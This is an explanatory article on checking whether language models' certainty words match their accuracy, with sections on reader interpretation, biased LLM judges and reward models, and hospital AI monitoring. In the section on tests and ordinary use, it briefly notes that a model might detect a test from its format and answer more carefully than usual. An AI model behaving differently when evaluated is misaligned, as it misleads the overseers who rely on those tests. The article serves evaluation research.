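A large sample can still mislead if it mixes subjects. Suppose "likely" is meant to indicate a 75% chance of being right, and a model uses it in 100 history answers, of which 90 are right, and 100 medical answers, of which 60 are right. Overall, 150 of the 200 answers are right, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, though it is 15 points too cautious about history and 15 points too confident about medicine. Adding more answers in the same proportions would only make the tester surer of the wrong conclusion. The radiologists Wang and colleagues studied made opposite errors of this kind on collapsed lung and infection.

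Liu and colleagues' results show some sign of this. Even when they tested phrases on the same dataset that had supplied the rates, the errors were 14 and 16 points for two datasets of mixed subjects, compared with 6 to 10 points for mathematics, medicine and law. One of the mixed datasets had only 229 test questions, which would inflate its error, but the other had 14,041.

### Does a phrase keep its meaning?

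Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model at least uses a given phrase at a consistent level of confidence. They measured confidence by how well a model's repeated answers agreed, and calculated its average for each phrase the model used, for 13 models and 11 datasets.

Within a dataset, these values predicted the model's confidence in new answers with an average error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. Between datasets, the error was 12 to 29 points. "Probably" may therefore express a different level of confidence in an answer about medicine than in one about film.

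The results also show why consistency isn't enough. A model whose every phrase stood for 80% confidence would be perfectly consistent, but its phrases wouldn't distinguish more certain claims from less certain ones. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the error across datasets fell from 22 points to 13, partly because the phrases' values moved closer together. Their spread, relative to their average, fell from 0.22 to 0.08. If the average confidence were 80%, the phrases would typically differ from it by about 6 points instead of 18.

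Most of the apparent consistency in the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash's phrases across datasets came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. The rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 is an identical order, but it fell to 0.39 when unhedged answers were excluded.

Rewording seems to matter less, though the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues tried five versions of their instructions on two small models, and the results changed only slightly, but they did not reword the questions. A fuller check would also include paraphrased questions and be repeated when the developer releases a new version of the model.

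### What do readers take the words to mean?

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people interpret certainty phrases with how GPT-4o uses them. The human figures came from decades of psychology research on 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. The researchers then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to science questions. People took "very likely" to mean 85%, but the fitted value was 36%. For "almost certain", the figures were 92% and 68%.

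The fitted values are not observed accuracy rates. "Likely" got a value of zero, compared with 71% for "I think", and it would be surprising if every "likely" answer had been wrong. Individual values may be unreliable because the fitting used a few hundred questions and averaged the phrases' values when an answer contained several. A plain count of correct answers for each phrase would be easier to interpret.

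The mismatch mattered in practice on school mathematics problems, though. When GPT-4o's phrases were interpreted using the values people assign to them, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing.

The human figures came from people who had not read GPT-4o's answers. A proper check would show complete answers to the intended readers, such as patients, and record the spread of their estimates as well as the average. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models interpret probability words much as people did in 20 earlier studies, but give somewhat higher numbers. Using models as the readers would be cheaper, but the results would include that difference.

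### What do readers do next?

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. Participants could search the web or open links to check its answers. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

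People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often. Scores for each step led people to check less themselves, apparently because they relied on the scores. Neither change made participants reliably more accurate. An uncertainty display can therefore reduce the checking it should encourage, and a survey of what readers think the display means wouldn't reveal this.

The experiment used numbers and colors rather than certainty phrases. But Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, while an impersonal version had less effect. A model that copied radiologists' impersonal style might therefore give weaker warnings.

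A developer who checks a model's uncertainty words only in English would miss differences between languages in the model's wording and in how people respond to it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. GPT-4o used phrases expressing moderate or strong certainty in 96% of its English answers, while 59% of its phrases in Japanese weakened the claim.

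### Do the hedges carry information?

Calibration alone can't detect a model that hedges every answer, so the check must also measure how informative the uncertainty words are. Suppose two hypothetical models each get 70 of 100 answers right. The first writes "probably" every time, which readers take to mean 70%. The second writes "very likely" (90%) on 50 answers and gets 45 right, and "possibly" (50%) on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Both are calibrated, but the second model's wording also shows readers which answers are more likely to be right.

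| Model | Calibration error | Average squared error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" on everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| "Very likely" or "possibly" | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

A tester could require a model's area under the curve to exceed 0.50 by more than the margin of error in each subject.

Even a score of 0.74 leaves many errors undetected. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report that published scores on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct answers. They argue for hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them, which keeps the useful ones available.

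Recent tests of stated confidence, which used numbers instead of words, found large differences between tasks:

- In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 on mathematics when it gave its confidence before solving a problem, and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards. If words behave the same way, a hedge written before the model has worked out its answer may be worth little.
- In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of 15 models had a worse average squared error than a guesser who picks among four options and always states 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best confidence score.
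- In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), confidence was unrelated to accuracy or ran the wrong way for five of six models. On this one unusual task, sending the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have been no help, and with some models it would have picked out the better answers.

### Answers that nobody can mark

These tests mostly use questions with known answers, but many real questions have no confirmed answer to check against. For example, someone may ask whether a headache is likely to be serious and never see a doctor about it.

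The answers that happen to get checked can misrepresent the rest. Suppose a model gives 1,000 "likely" answers and 750 are right. If users report back on half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, the developer hears about 125 wrong answers and 75 right ones. "Likely" answers would then seem to be right 38% of the time instead of 75%. It is better to choose answers at random and pay experts to investigate them, though some will remain unresolved. The tester should report how many, because the unresolved answers are probably harder than the rest.

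### When another model marks the answers

Expert marking is slow, so researchers often use a second model as the judge. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether hedges affect the marks these models give. They added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had already marked, without changing the content, and gave the judge models the correct answers.

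When GPT-4o judged one set of answers, it accepted 92.7% of the correct ones if they were unhedged but 73.7% if they were hedged. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6%, compared with 82.1%). Human judges were about equally accurate on both, with 87.3% of their verdicts correct on unhedged answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

A bias this large could ruin a calibration check. Suppose 75 of 100 "likely" answers are right, as they should be. At those rates, GPT-4o would accept about 55 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, so only 58% would appear to be right. The judge's errors would make the model look badly overconfident, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

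The size and direction of the bias depend on the judge. For the same correct answers, Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell only about 7 points on answers from a different chatbot.

These judges are old, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in all five of the reward models it tested. Reward models score answers during training. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, the opposite of what a developer would want. Their accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. The researchers reduced the bias by removing the part of each model's internal signal associated with hedging.

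Judges may penalize hedges even more when there is no correct answer to compare with. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored job interview answers and gave hedged ones an average of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28.

As a simple precaution, the tester can remove the certainty phrase before the judge sees the answer. This works for "probably 1861" but less well for "pneumonia or possibly a collapsed lung", where the hedge is part of the claim. So people should also grade a random sample of hedged and unhedged answers, which lets the tester measure the judge's errors on each kind.

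### Tests differ from ordinary use

Liu and colleagues told their models to include a certainty phrase, and Liu and Cohan told theirs to use one when uncertain. Most users give no such instruction, and earlier tests found that models rarely hedged unless told to. A model might also detect a test from its format and answer more carefully than usual. Testers can reduce both problems by sampling ordinary conversations, with users' permission, and marking the hedges in them.

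How often a model's "likely" answers are right depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model writes "likely" on 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If half of its answers in a test are right, 75% of its "likely" answers are right. If users ask harder questions and only 30% of its answers are right, that share falls to 56%, though the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed.

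In Liu and colleagues' datasets, the accuracy of answers containing a given uncertainty phrase tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy (average correlation 0.76). A developer should therefore recount how often the answers with each phrase are correct after release, and again whenever the users or their questions change.

### How hospitals monitor imaging AI

Hospitals have begun to monitor AI after installing it, though they mostly check its findings rather than its wording. The American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced a national registry called Assess-AI in late 2024. According to ACR (2026), it covers 12 uses of AI, including detecting bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lung and neck fractures. An undated article, Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, reported that four health systems were fully using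 the registry and dozens more were preparing to join.

ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain how it works:

1. The hospital submits the AI's result and the radiologist's report, with identifying details removed.
2. A language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain. In ACR's example, it must answer "positive" or "negative".
3. The registry calculates how often the AI's results match these labels.
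4. The hospital compares its rate with national figures and with those of similar hospitals.

Hospitals can then investigate the mismatches themselves. They can detect a sudden change, for example after a new scanner arrives, without labeling thousands of reports by hand.

However, an AI can match the report and still be wrong. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a small bleed, the registry counts that as agreement. ACR calls the labels "surrogate ground truth" because a model extracts them and no radiologist checks each one. The extraction also adds errors. Klenske, in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin*, describes a similar yes-or-no labeling project in which the best of eight models at one hospital was about 95% accurate. Accuracy depended on how well structured the reports were.

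Hedged reports cause a different problem, because "cannot exclude a small bleed" is neither positive nor negative. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding, and the radiologists' reports confirm 70, rule out 10 and hedge on 20. The AI agrees with the radiologists on 90% of these scans if the language model labels every hedged report positive, but on only 70% if it labels them all negative. The same choice had an even larger effect in the research on X-rays and pneumonia.

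Comparisons between hospitals also become less reliable. Two hospitals with the same AI and similar patients could get different scores because one has radiologists who hedge more. A hospital's score could also change when it updates the language model, even if the AI performs the same.

A yes-or-no label also discards the information needed to check an AI's own uncertainty words. "Possible bleed" and "probable bleed" may both become "positive", so nobody can tell whether the AI was doubtful about the same scans as the radiologist. An "uncertain" label like CheXpert's would still combine the two phrases. A hospital that investigates only mismatches would also overlook many patients with hedged reports. If the AI flags a scan and the language model turns the radiologist's "possible bleed" into "positive", the registry records a match, and the hospital has no particular reason to find out whether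 the patient was bleeding. The registry could instead keep the original phrase and check hedged cases against a later scan or operation, much as breast imaging audits compare reports with biopsies.
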